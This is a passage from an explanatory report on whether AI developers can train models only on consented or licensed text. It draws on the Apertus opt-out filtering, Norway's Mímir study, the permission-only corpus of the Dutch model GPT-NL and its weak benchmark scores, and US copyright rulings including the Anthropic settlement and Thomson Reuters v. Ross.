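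Small sites also made up for the large ones lost to filtering, so the mix of topics and formats stayed almost the same, with slightly less news and science and slightly more personal blogging. This may explain why all three models scored 42.0 on HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes on which Comma scored below every rival. Most bloggers do not block crawlers, so data filtered by opt-outs contains plenty of the personal writing missing from Comma's training data.

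The experiment also trained both models on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens, so the model trained on filtered data used other pages in place of the removed ones. A developer who needs nearly all the usable text on the web could not replace the missing 8% so easily.

Larger models might lose more, because they memorize more of their training data. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles. The unfiltered model scored 28.9% and the filtered one 27.5%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.8% without being shown the articles. It may have memorized them or inferred the answers. Tests on a small model can't measure how much of that ability a larger model would lose if such articles were removed from its training data.

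The results from longer training are mixed. The medical text made a clear difference to the two medical tests after 1.7 trillion tokens, but not after 100 billion. Across Pinocchio as a whole, however, the gap became less prominent with longer training. Further opt-outs are a more predictable danger. The simulated news opt-out was harmless, but nobody has simulated an opt-out by every scientific and medical publisher, which the existing gap suggests would do more damage.

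### Applying today's refusals to yesterday's web

Apertus is the closest thing to a full-scale trial of the opt-out rule. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes its training on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, more than 30 times as much text as in Comma's filtered dataset. About 40% of the tokens are not English.

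The Apertus team ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large web datasets and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. If a site's January 2025 robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the blocked pages from every crawl back to 2013, including pages crawled before the site objected. If a site had no file or had gone offline, they treated its text as usable. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. The OSAI Index, a guide to how open AI models are, links to the team's published lists of blocked domains.

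*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the next version, reports applying the same rule to MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Excluding the sites known to refuse removed about 2% of the collection. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files the team had on record would have removed about 96%. Having a file on record is not consent, so an opt-in rule could remove even more.

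The team could not apply opt-outs to some image datasets, because those datasets record only where a picture is hosted, not the page it appeared on. Text that the developers excluded may also have influenced Apertus 1.5 indirectly, through other models. Apertus 1.5 was trained on reasoning examples generated by larger models, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models evaluated the 8-billion-parameter version's answers in the last stage of training.

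### How Apertus scores

According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, most developers who respect opt-outs do so only at the time of crawling. Rival models are therefore a rough guide to performance without the retroactive filter, though some of them may have used one.

The first 8-billion-parameter Apertus was competitive before post-training, averaging 65.8 on six tests of general language understanding, against 64.0 for OLMo 2 7B, a fully open American model, and 65.4 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The larger Apertus did worse for its size, scoring 65.2 on MMLU, while OLMo 2 32B scored 71.9 with fewer than half the parameters. The filter is probably not the main reason. The team suspected the adjustments it made during training were too small, and Xu and colleagues later got better results by doubling them.

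Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, was made by training the same models further. The table compares it with recent rivals after post-training, with their optional step-by-step reasoning switched off. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MATH contains competition math problems.

| Model | Training data published? | MMLU | IFEval | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
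| **Apertus 1.5 8B** | Yes | 70.5 | 87.1 | 41.2 | 68.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yes | 67.1 | 82.8 | 59.4 | 81.6 |
| Marin 8B | Yes | 63.5 | 65.2 | 31.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | No | 83.7 | 84.3 | 71.4 | 88.3 |
| **Apertus 1.5 70B** | Yes | 76.5 | 87.8 | 52.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 80.1 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 86.9 |
| K2-V2 70B | Yes | 88.1 | 31.1 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | No | 89.5 | 88.0 | 74.9 | 96.2 |

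The smaller Apertus model beats the other two fully open models, OLMo 3 and Marin, on general knowledge and instruction following, but is well behind OLMo 3 in mathematics and programming. Qwen3.5 9B is far ahead of all three on MMLU. OLMo 3 and Marin trail it by even more than Apertus does, so the opt-out filter can't be the main reason all three score lower than Qwen.

The evidence is less favorable for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, which scores 11.6 points lower on MMLU than K2-V2, a model that is the same size and also fully open. Before post-training, however, K2-V2 led by only 3.5 points on a version of the same test. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from post-training, while the opt-out filter acts mainly on pretraining text. Xu and colleagues also trained the larger model on half the tokens they had planned, to free computing time for the next version. None of this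 proves that the filter did not reduce performance at this size, and settling the question would require training a second 70-billion-parameter model without it.

The filter has not noticeably reduced Apertus's knowledge of dangerous subjects. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Before post-training, the smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 53.2%, compared with 54.5% for OLMo 3 and 54.3% for Llama 3.1.

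Apertus is not a frontier model. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the supercomputing centre's release announcement (CSCS, 2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The Swiss canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says Apertus 2 will arrive in "months, not years".

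### Norwegian books and newspapers

The Swiss experiment removed web pages, but many of the most carefully edited works are not freely available on the web. After publishers' organisations asked Norway's government for compensation in 2023, the culture ministry commissioned the National Library to test the value of such works. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of this study, called the Mímir Project. The rightholders agreed to the research, and the team kept the models trained on protected works private.

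The team built a base dataset of 40 billion words of web text, public documents, code and out-of-copyright works, and an extended dataset of 82 billion words, including 26 billion from protected books and newspapers. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each for the same number of steps, which meant about three passes over the base dataset and two over the extended one. They also repeated the comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing French model, and tested the models on 28 Norwegian tasks, including summarising, translation and factual questions.

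Adding both the books and the newspapers tended to improve performance. This comparison is less controlled than the Swiss one because the extended dataset also had twice as many words. The extra text included foreign-language material, which the team added to keep the balance of languages steady. But by the four-pass rule, three passes over the base dataset should do little harm, so its smaller size probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

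The Norwegian result probably differs from the Swiss one because protected works made up nearly a third of the extended Norwegian dataset, while the Swiss filter removed 8% of an English one. English also has millions of small sites that cover the same topics as an excluded newspaper, and Norwegian has far fewer. A consent rule would probably reduce model performance more in small languages unless developers bought licences.

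Some protected works seem to improve a model more than others. The team continued training the base-dataset model on nine selections of protected text, and fiction appeared to make it worse. Few of the tasks test storytelling, so this does not show that novels are useless for training. The fiction collection was also less than half the size of the non-fiction one, so the model repeated it more often in the same number of steps. Still, a developer with a limited budget for Norwegian licences would probably gain more on tasks like these from newspapers and non-fiction than from novels.

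## GPT-NL: a model trained only with permission

The Norwegian publishers allowed only research use, but Dutch news publishers have licensed their archives for GPT-NL, a model that its makers intend to sell. GPT-NL comes closest to following a full consent rule. Its developers use a text only if the owner has agreed in writing or released it under a permissive licence, or if it is in the public domain.

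Three Dutch organisations are building GPT-NL: TNO, the national institute for applied research; SURF, the computing cooperative of Dutch universities; and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. They announced the project in November 2023 as a way to make the country less dependent on foreign technology (TNO, *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model*, 2023). The Ministry of Economic Affairs funded the project. TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) gives a starting budget of €13.5 million and a team of about 25.

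The team trained the 26-billion-parameter model on just under 2 trillion tokens between June and December 2025, using 88 Nvidia H100 chips. It is meant for summarising, simplifying official language and answering questions from documents the user supplies. According to *System Architecture Document* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), the team thought a model of about 7 billion parameters would be too weak for this and one of 70 billion too expensive.

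### What counts as permission

Van Oort and colleagues accept publicly downloadable text that is in the public domain or released under CC0 (a Creative Commons notice by which owners give up their rights) or CC BY (a licence that requires credit). For program code, they accept only a few common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0. They reject any licence that forbids commercial use or altered versions. Everything else needs the owner's written consent.

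Wikipedia fails this test because of its share-alike licence. Van Oort and colleagues reason that training text alters a model's weights (its connection strengths) and that models sometimes memorise passages, so a court might treat the whole model as an adaptation of its training text. A model trained on Wikipedia might then have to carry Wikipedia's licence, which would be awkward for a product that TNO wants to license commercially. They concede that the law is unsettled and say they chose the cautious reading, as KL3M's developers had done before them.

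In *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), an analysis for Open Future, a think tank that works on open access to knowledge, Paul Keller calls the assumption that share-alike terms reach model weights "almost certainly not true", citing legal work by Senftleben and Szkalej (2024). GPT-NL's policy also applies this cautious reading inconsistently, because it accepts CC BY text. If a model is an adaptation of its training text, the duty to credit authors under CC BY should pass to the model as well, and KL3M's developers doubted that any model could meet such a duty.

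GPT-NL excludes Wikipedia, which a consent rule as defined here would allow. Its results may therefore overstate the drawbacks of such a rule.

The project also leaves out most of the open web. European law lets developers mine pages unless the owners have refused, and owners may refuse in any machine-readable form. Van Oort and colleagues know of no readily available crawler that recognises all forms of refusal with an acceptable error rate. Common Crawl checks robots.txt but may miss refusals made in other ways. Advocate General Szpunar's later opinion does not solve this problem, because developers would still have to detect every refusal. The team also excludes these pages because it believes developers should ask for permission, and it presumes that owners of text in the legal grey area did not mean it for training.

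The team took very little text from the web. With partners in Belgium and the Netherlands, it built a tool that searches each page's code for a Creative Commons licence and records where the licence appears, which helps to show whether it covers the text. Seven Common Crawl snapshots yielded about 2.8 billion Dutch tokens with such a licence. The team then dropped every site whose licence was too restrictive, checked the largest remaining sites by hand and discarded those it had not checked. That left 37 million words, under 2% of the starting amount. Much of the loss comes from the ban on share-alike and non-commercial terms, so a looser definition of permission would have kept more.

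### Council minutes and old books

Existing open collections offered little modern Dutch. Common Corpus had about 8 billion Dutch tokens, mostly from texts around 140 years old. The GPT-NL team therefore went to archives, ministries, courts and museums and ended up with 36 billion tokens of publishable Dutch. Agreements with news publishers and other partners added about 25 billion more, which the project does not publish.

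The table combines the public and private text. Its last two columns show how much the team repeated the text to reach nearly 2 trillion tokens. The number of passes is an average calculated from the totals, because some text arrived after training began.

| Text | Distinct tokens (billions) | Tokens used in training (billions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 61 | 447 | 7.3 |
| English | 208 | 1,084 | 5.2 |
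| Program code | 232 | 277 | 1.2 |
| Other languages, mainly German and Danish | 48 | 172 | 3.5 |
| Total | 549 | 1,979 | 3.6 |

Papers from municipal councils and other local bodies are the largest Dutch source in the public corpus, at 14.1 billion tokens. Together with national announcements, other government documents, court rulings and parliamentary papers, they make up nearly two thirds of it. About three quarters of the English text comes from public-domain works, many of them old books and newspapers. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the public corpus has little recent information about the world compared with web collections.

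Permission did not guarantee that the text was harmless either. Van Oort and colleagues write that the historical archives contain "a lot of harmful content", but the team kept them because they record Dutch culture. To limit the effect of this content, the team generally planned to repeat riskier collections less often during training.

The team was less strict about some English text than about Wikipedia. It took 48 billion tokens of research papers that Common Corpus had drawn from OpenAlex, a source Comma's developers had rejected. Van Oort and colleagues say they further curated the text from existing collections for compliance, but the project still depends on licence labels that others assigned for much of its English text.

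### Reworded facts and translated videos

Without Wikipedia, the team needed another source of general knowledge in Dutch. It used Wikidata, a sister project under CC0 that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. One triple links Willem-Alexander, the Dutch king, to the title Prince of Orange. A script turned each triple into a simple Dutch sentence. The sentences were repetitive and often unnatural, so the team had Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft, reword them. The team also removed trivial facts and, to protect private individuals, entries on people without a Wikipedia page. This produced 1.3 billion tokens, though van Oort and colleagues admit that the prose is still worse than human writing.

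Translated video transcripts supplied 6.2 billion tokens. The team used MADLAD-400, an open translation model, to translate English and Spanish transcripts of openly licensed YouTube videos, and rated the translations low in quality. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues print one sample, a stiff, literal translation of a video about cryptocurrencies.

Together the two methods account for a fifth of the Dutch in the public corpus. Van Oort and colleagues set a limit on such text by distinguishing two types of synthetic data:

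- **Type 1** starts from a source that the developer may use and can point to. Translating a transcript is Type 1, and so is turning a database into sentences.
- **Type 2** comes from asking a model to write something new on a topic, such as an encyclopaedia entry. The facts come out of the model's training, so nobody may be able to trace them or show that the source was lawful.

GPT-NL's corpus contains only Type 1, because the team wanted to avoid invented facts and limit what it calls leakage from the rewriting models. The distinction is easy to apply because a reviewer can compare each output with the text or database entry behind it. However, it is better at keeping out invented facts than at keeping out the rewriting models' style. The Dutch wording came from Phi-4 and MADLAD-400, which learned to write Dutch from their own training text. A consent rule covering the whole data lineage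 would also require permission for that text.

### What the publishers agreed to

TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced the agreement with the publishers on 17 July. NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of Dutch news publishers, brought in archives from more than 30 national and regional titles, and the news agency ANP also joined. Selmar Smit, one of the project's founders, called the agreement "the biggest milestone so far" in Vels's interview *Founder GPT-NL* (2025).

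Training had begun a month earlier, so the team added the archives only from the second pass over the data. Together with other late additions, they tripled the Dutch text that the team rated as high quality, from 15 to 46 billion tokens. They also added subjects that council minutes don't usually cover, such as a local story about a boy from Middelburg whose skill at the video game Call of Duty won him a trip to Los Angeles.

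The publishers receive nothing in advance. Open Future reports that half of the net revenue from GPT-NL licences goes into a common fund that pays contributors according to use. This arrangement let a project with €13.5 million obtain archives it could hardly have bought outright, but it leaves the publishers with the commercial risk. If nobody buys the model, Keller writes, their half comes to "50% of next to nothing". He would prefer a levy on the revenue of all commercial models.

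The publishers had reasons other than money to accept. News organisations had seen AI companies take their articles without asking, and the chairman of NDP Nieuwsmedia told TNO that the deal sets a precedent that should strengthen journalism's position. The publishers also obtained technical safeguards to prevent anyone from extracting their articles from the model. They seem unlikely to offer a large American company the same terms, so the deal is better evidence that owners will consent than of what their consent would cost a frontier developer.

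The team first planned to let contributors withdraw consent whenever they liked, but found that it could not retrain the model for each departure or make sure that every customer switched to the newest version. Under the present terms, when a contributor leaves, the project either takes measures to stop the contributor's material from reappearing in the model's output or keeps paying the contributor until the next version comes out.

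The Auteursbond, a Dutch authors' organisation, says it is unclear whether and how journalists will share in any revenue, according to Open Future.

### Scores on four Dutch tests

TNO published GPT-NL's benchmark results in December 2025, deep in a 109-page technical document. They drew little attention until June 2026, when Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the forensic institute's part of the project until September 2025, analysed them in a blog post. He compared GPT-NL with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, two older models the project had used as reference points, and with Mistral Small 3.2, a newer French model. According to Open Future, at least two of the three beat GPT-NL on each of four Dutch tests, although none of them focused specifically on Dutch.

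Keller then added Apertus 8B to compare GPT-NL with a model trained under the opt-out rule. Both are base models. The GPT-NL scores below come from de Oliveira Filho and colleagues.

| Test | Task | GPT-NL | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaLA-nl | Tell correct Dutch sentences from faulty ones | 19 | Comfortably higher |
| SQuAD-nl | Answer questions about a given passage | 51 | Comfortably higher |
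| MMLU-nl | Answer exam questions from many subjects | 2 | 41.46 |
| WikiLingua-nl | Summarise Dutch text | 61 | Higher |

The benchmarks use different scales. On ScaLA-nl and MMLU-nl, 0 means no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, so a score of 2 on MMLU-nl's exam questions shows almost no measurable knowledge. The SQuAD-nl score is the percentage of answers that match the expected wording exactly. Summaries are scored on their similarity to a reference text, and even poor ones score fairly high. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues call GPT-NL's summarisation score of 61 acceptable, whereas Keller considers it the practical minimum, about what a small model gets if it cannot summarise Dutch well.

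That disagreement matters because summarising is one of the tasks GPT-NL was built for. In February 2026 its product manager, Saskia Lensink, told TNO that the model already summarised better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3". She may have been referring to a different test or a later version.

The near-zero score on exam questions also needs careful interpretation. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues point out that this test, like ScaLA-nl, requires multiple-choice answers, a format they describe as a problem for the model. In English tests that the team ran during training, GPT-NL scored about 80% on PIQA, above Comma-2T, and about 40% on the harder ARC questions, somewhat below Comma-2T. GPT-NL has evidently learned more than a score of 2 suggests. But the format doesn't fully explain the low score, because Apertus handled the same format, and GPT-NL's scores on Dutch exam questions also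 stayed near chance in the tests during training.

GPT-NL did well on one task. It scored 90% at judging whether Dutch book reviews were positive or negative.

### How much to blame on the consent policy

Keller concedes that his comparison is not a controlled experiment, yet he concludes that abstaining from lawful data "produces a model that cannot compete". The evidence does not support so firm a conclusion. He treats Apertus's win as more telling because it is the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters against GPT-NL's 26 billion. But Apertus's developers trained it on nearly eight times as many tokens, using more than twice as much computation overall.

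Comma-2T was trained with far less computation than GPT-NL, yet it scored about twice what guessing would on the English version of the exam test, so a ban on unlicensed text does not by itself reduce a model to guessing. However, Comma's developers used Wikipedia and StackExchange, and GPT-NL's developers interpret share-alike licences in a way that rules out both.

The need for permission is only one reason the corpus was small. Dutch has fewer writers than English. The team had limited time and money to find text, and van Oort and colleagues do not claim to have found all the permissively licensed Dutch text. The team also deliberately excluded most other languages. It removed private details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and its filters were sometimes too strict and removed text by mistake, according to *GPT-NL* (2026), an article by Privacy First, a Dutch privacy organisation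 that had given the project an award.

For Dutch, refusing to use the open web probably did the most damage. Rijgersberg notes that one web collection, HPLT v3.0, has more than 150 billion Dutch tokens, enough to more than triple GPT-NL's 61 billion if added. Rijgersberg counts under 55 billion for GPT-NL, which is about what remains without the synthetic text. The team instead repeated its Dutch text about seven times on average, which exceeds the four-pass rule, and that rule is probably too generous for a model of this size. Some of the web text would have been duplicates or junk, so the true loss is smaller than the difference in token counts.

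The explanation is weaker for English. Common Corpus alone had far more openly licensed text than the project used, and Comma's developers found good material that GPT-NL's policy excluded only because of its share-alike terms. A richer developer under the same consent rule could have done better. Measuring how much the rule weakened the model would require training the same 26-billion-parameter model again with the Dutch web added and everything else unchanged, which nobody has done.

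Customers would use the model after instruction tuning, which Rijgersberg expects to raise the scores somewhat but seldom dramatically.

### The project's defence

In September 2026, three months after the criticism, the team explained its choices to Privacy First without mentioning the benchmarks. It acknowledged that more data often improves performance and that it had been tempted to relax its principles. It said it kept to them partly because working inside TNO allowed it to make decisions that were not purely commercial. It added that GPT-NL is not meant to compete with the largest frontier models and is strongest in specialised uses for organisations that want control over their data and systems.

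Van Oort and colleagues had given a more technical defence. They designed GPT-NL to explain information that a search system retrieves from a trusted database, so the model needs to know less itself. TNO had also argued in general terms, in *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026), that a model can score low on a benchmark and still suit a particular task. These arguments are a reasonable answer to the result on exam questions, but not to the result on SQuAD-nl, where the model has the relevant passage and only has to find the answer. That task is close to GPT-NL's intended job, and Apertus was comfortably better at it.

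The pilots should give a fairer test. Five began in early 2026, and Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reported plans for ten by the spring. One pilot uses GPT-NL in Gem, a chatbot that answers residents' questions for nearly thirty municipalities. Another compares it with the best model civil servants now have for writing letters in plain language. The Interior Ministry is comparing GPT-NL's answers with those of a commercial model in an assistant for government services, and the forensic institute is checking whether a fine-tuned version sorts evidence better than the models the institute uses now.

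TNO had planned a wider release, including access for researchers, for the second half of 2026. In the September article, the team mentioned further work with companies, public bodies and other partners but gave no release date.

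## The Anthropic book settlement and the Ross ruling

TNO asked Dutch publishers for permission as a matter of policy. In the United States, authors and publishers have sued to make developers ask, but the main rulings so far have not made a licence a general condition of training. A developer can still lose in court for pirating books, or for copying a rival's material to build a competing product.

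US judges weigh four factors when deciding a fair-use defence: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The defendant's case on the first factor is stronger if the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

### Bought books and pirated books

In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections, including Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Later it bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the pirated and scanned copies in a permanent digital library and chose texts from it to train its Claude models.

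In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each kind of copying. He found that training was fair use because it was highly transformative: Anthropic used the books to train a model to produce new text. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also found that scanning was fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies, whatever it later did with them. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarises the ruling as permitting training on legally purchased books.

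On the ladder of rules described earlier, this is "lawful access only", under which a developer must buy the book but does not need the author's consent.

The piracy claim still exposed Anthropic to large damages. Alsup let the authors represent everyone whose registered books were in the two pirate collections, and the class eventually covered 482,460 works. Courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. The two sides agreed on settlement terms in August 2025, before trial.

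### What the $1.5 billion paid for

Alsup has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Under the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before costs. After the lawyers' fees and expenses that the judge allowed, roughly $2,855 a work would remain if owners claimed every work. By April 2026, they had claimed 91.3%. Authors and publishers divide each payment according to their contracts or a default split.

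Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals against the settlement have been filed.

The payment settles authors' claims about downloading and copying before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything Anthropic does later, or over text that its models produce. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files unless the law requires it to keep them as evidence. It told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

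The settlement does not require Anthropic to license books for future training. Some authors objected and asked for licensing schemes, the deletion of models or an end to training on scanned books, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement's scope. Anthropic could therefore buy a used copy of one of the same novels, scan it and train on it, and Alsup's reasoning would support its defence. Other courts could disagree, because his ruling does not bind them. The settlement sets no precedent either, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

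The settlement's $3,000 per book is a poor guide to the price of a licence. It is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750 for infringement, and Anthropic agreed to it under threat of a far larger award. Multiplying it across a whole training corpus would give an enormous bill, but the parties negotiated it to settle a lawsuit, not to set a fee for training.

The settlement offers useful evidence on whether a developer could find the people it would have to ask. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 possible rightholders, covering 99.98% of the works, and expected the whole job to cost about $15 million, or $31 a work, which is small compared with the payments. But these works were unusually easy to trace. Each had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely US copyright registration, whereas forum posts have no comparable register, and more than 170 publishers supplied contact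 details.

Only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, arrived on time. Authors who stayed in the settlement were accepting compensation for something that had already happened, so the low number of opt-outs does not show that nearly all authors would agree to training.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the training of Llama. He also ruled for the developer on training, but he thought training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works and reduce sales of the originals. He thought typical romance and spy novels were especially vulnerable. The authors lost because they had offered almost no evidence of such harm.

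Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. If later plaintiffs prove the harm Chhabria described, developers might need licences for large categories of writing even if they bought every copy lawfully. That would be much closer to a consent rule than anything in the Anthropic case.

### What Ross copied

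The first US appeals court to rule on AI training considered a much older and simpler system, a legal search engine that the start-up Ross Intelligence built in competition with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Court opinions are in the public domain, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. The court had to decide whether Ross could use the headnotes to train its product.

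*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how the copying worked. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. It labelled the passages great, good, topical or irrelevant so the program could learn which passages answer which questions. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes. The "great" answers were most often the passages that Westlaw had already linked to those headnotes, so Ross benefited from the judgement of Westlaw's editors as well as their wording.

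Ross's finished search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million public court opinions and never displayed a headnote. In February 2025, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair-use defence. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld his decision on 29 September 2026.

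### Why the fair-use defence failed

Ross argued that training gave the headnotes a new purpose, because only a program read them. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the judges looked at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build another product for the same purpose. The court called this use "minimally transformative, at best".

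Ross did not need the headnotes. Its contractor could have written questions from the ten million free opinions, but used headnotes because that was faster. The court also counted this against Ross when it considered the amount taken, even though Ross had copied only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The nature of the work slightly favoured Ross, since headnotes are largely factual. The court sided with Thomson Reuters on market harm because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

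The same court had been more permissive about copying in April 2026. In *ASTM v. UpCodes*, it held that a website probably made fair use of privately written technical standards by republishing them word for word. Governments had incorporated the standards into building codes, and the site republished them to show people the law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that the standards body had failed to prove that the site was taking its market. Ross, by contrast, advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw, and some law firms switched to it.

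Several accounts make the Ross decision sound broader than it is. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) states in its headline that such training "isn't fair use" and mentions only in the line below that the product was a direct competitor. Montgomery-Reeves states that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", because it created no new expression, and calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

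Lawyers nevertheless expect the Ross ruling's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argues that the ruling's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). By contrast, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

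Madigan is partly right. If a court judges training by the product it serves, a developer cannot win simply by arguing that no human reads the training data. A chatbot that people consult instead of a newspaper looks rather like Ross. This reasoning is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because training on the same article may help it summarise the news, write software and translate letters. The Third Circuit had no reason to decide which of those purposes should count.

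### Does each licence strengthen the next claim?

Market harm can include lost licence fees as well as lost sales, and Bibas relied partly on this point. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports his view that an effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough". He also put the burden of proof on Ross, which had not shown that such a market could not exist, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

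Developers object that counting the unpaid fee as harm is circular. A developer owes a fee only if it needs permission, and the court is trying to decide whether it does.

This circularity could also increase over time. If a cautious developer buys a licence from one newspaper simply to avoid a lawsuit, the next newspaper can cite the deal as proof of a market. That strengthens the newspaper's claim and gives other developers more reason to pay. OpenAI has licensed material from the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, so publishers suing it can cite those contracts as evidence of a market.

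A federal appeals court in New York addressed this objection in 1994, when it ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying journal articles for its scientists. A clearing house already sold permission to make such copies. The court counted lost fees only in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and it did not treat the existence of a licence as decisive. Never counting unpaid fees would also create a practical problem, because developers could prevent a market from forming by refusing to pay, then defend themselves by saying that no market exists.

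The reply is weaker when a use is transformative, because US courts have held that copyright owners can't control a transformative use merely by offering to license it. This explains much of the disagreement among the trial judges. Alsup and Chhabria found training transformative and refused to count lost training fees, while Bibas found Ross's use untransformative and counted them.

On appeal, Thomson Reuters again claimed harm to a market for training data, one of three market harms that Sterne Kessler lists. But according to Brinsa, the Third Circuit based its conclusion on market harm on Ross's attempt to replace Westlaw. That reasoning avoids the circularity, because a lost Westlaw subscription is a loss whether or not anybody sells training data. The appeals court could uphold Bibas's result without having to adopt all his reasoning, so the Ross case only weakly supports the idea that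 a licensing market alone defeats fair use.

If other courts adopt that idea, the United States could move toward paid licences without passing a law. News groups, academic publishers and record companies can organise a market, but bloggers and forum users mostly cannot. Developers would then pay for professional work and keep taking everyday writing for free. They would still have the kind of text that Comma lacked, but most of the people who wrote it would have no say in how it is used.

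### The cases against OpenAI and a bill in Congress

The next large test may come from New York, where one federal court is handling suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by *The New York Times*, other newspapers and groups of authors. Unlike Ross, these cases involve generative models. The newspapers also complain about what the models produce, including near-copies of articles, an issue that was not part of Ross and that the authors in the Anthropic case did not raise. The New York court is outside the Third Circuit and free to disagree with it.

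Congress could settle the matter more directly. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that use their copyrighted works or personal data for AI training without express prior consent. For copyrighted work, this is close to a consent rule. The bill has not passed, and if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

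### Other countries

Other governments have chosen quite different rules. The last column shows whether an owner can refuse, which matters more to a consent rule than whether the owner gets paid.

| Place | Legal position | Can an owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The 2019 directive sets an opt-out rule. The Court of Justice's ruling on language models is pending. | Yes, by opting out |
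| Germany | EU rules apply. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI needed permission for song lyrics that its models had memorised. | Yes, by opting out, and memorised text may need a licence anyway |
| United Kingdom | The mining exception covers only non-commercial research. The government backed away from an opt-out rule after creators objected. | Yes, for commercial training carried out in the UK |
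| India | A government committee proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025, with royalties for rightholders. | No, under the proposal |
| Australia | The government ruled out a mining exception in October 2025. | Yes |
| Japan | A 2018 amendment allows copying for data analysis, including by companies, unless it unreasonably harms the owner. | Usually not |

Australia's position may change. Harfield reports growing opposition in November 2026 to a new proposal there on AI and copyright.

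India's proposal would require payment but not consent. Developers could use any work they had lawfully accessed, and a central body would collect royalties for the owners. A novelist might receive money from every developer but be unable to refuse any of them. This would avoid hundreds of thousands of negotiations, but it would meet a consent rule only if the rule's drafters counted a state-imposed licence as consent.

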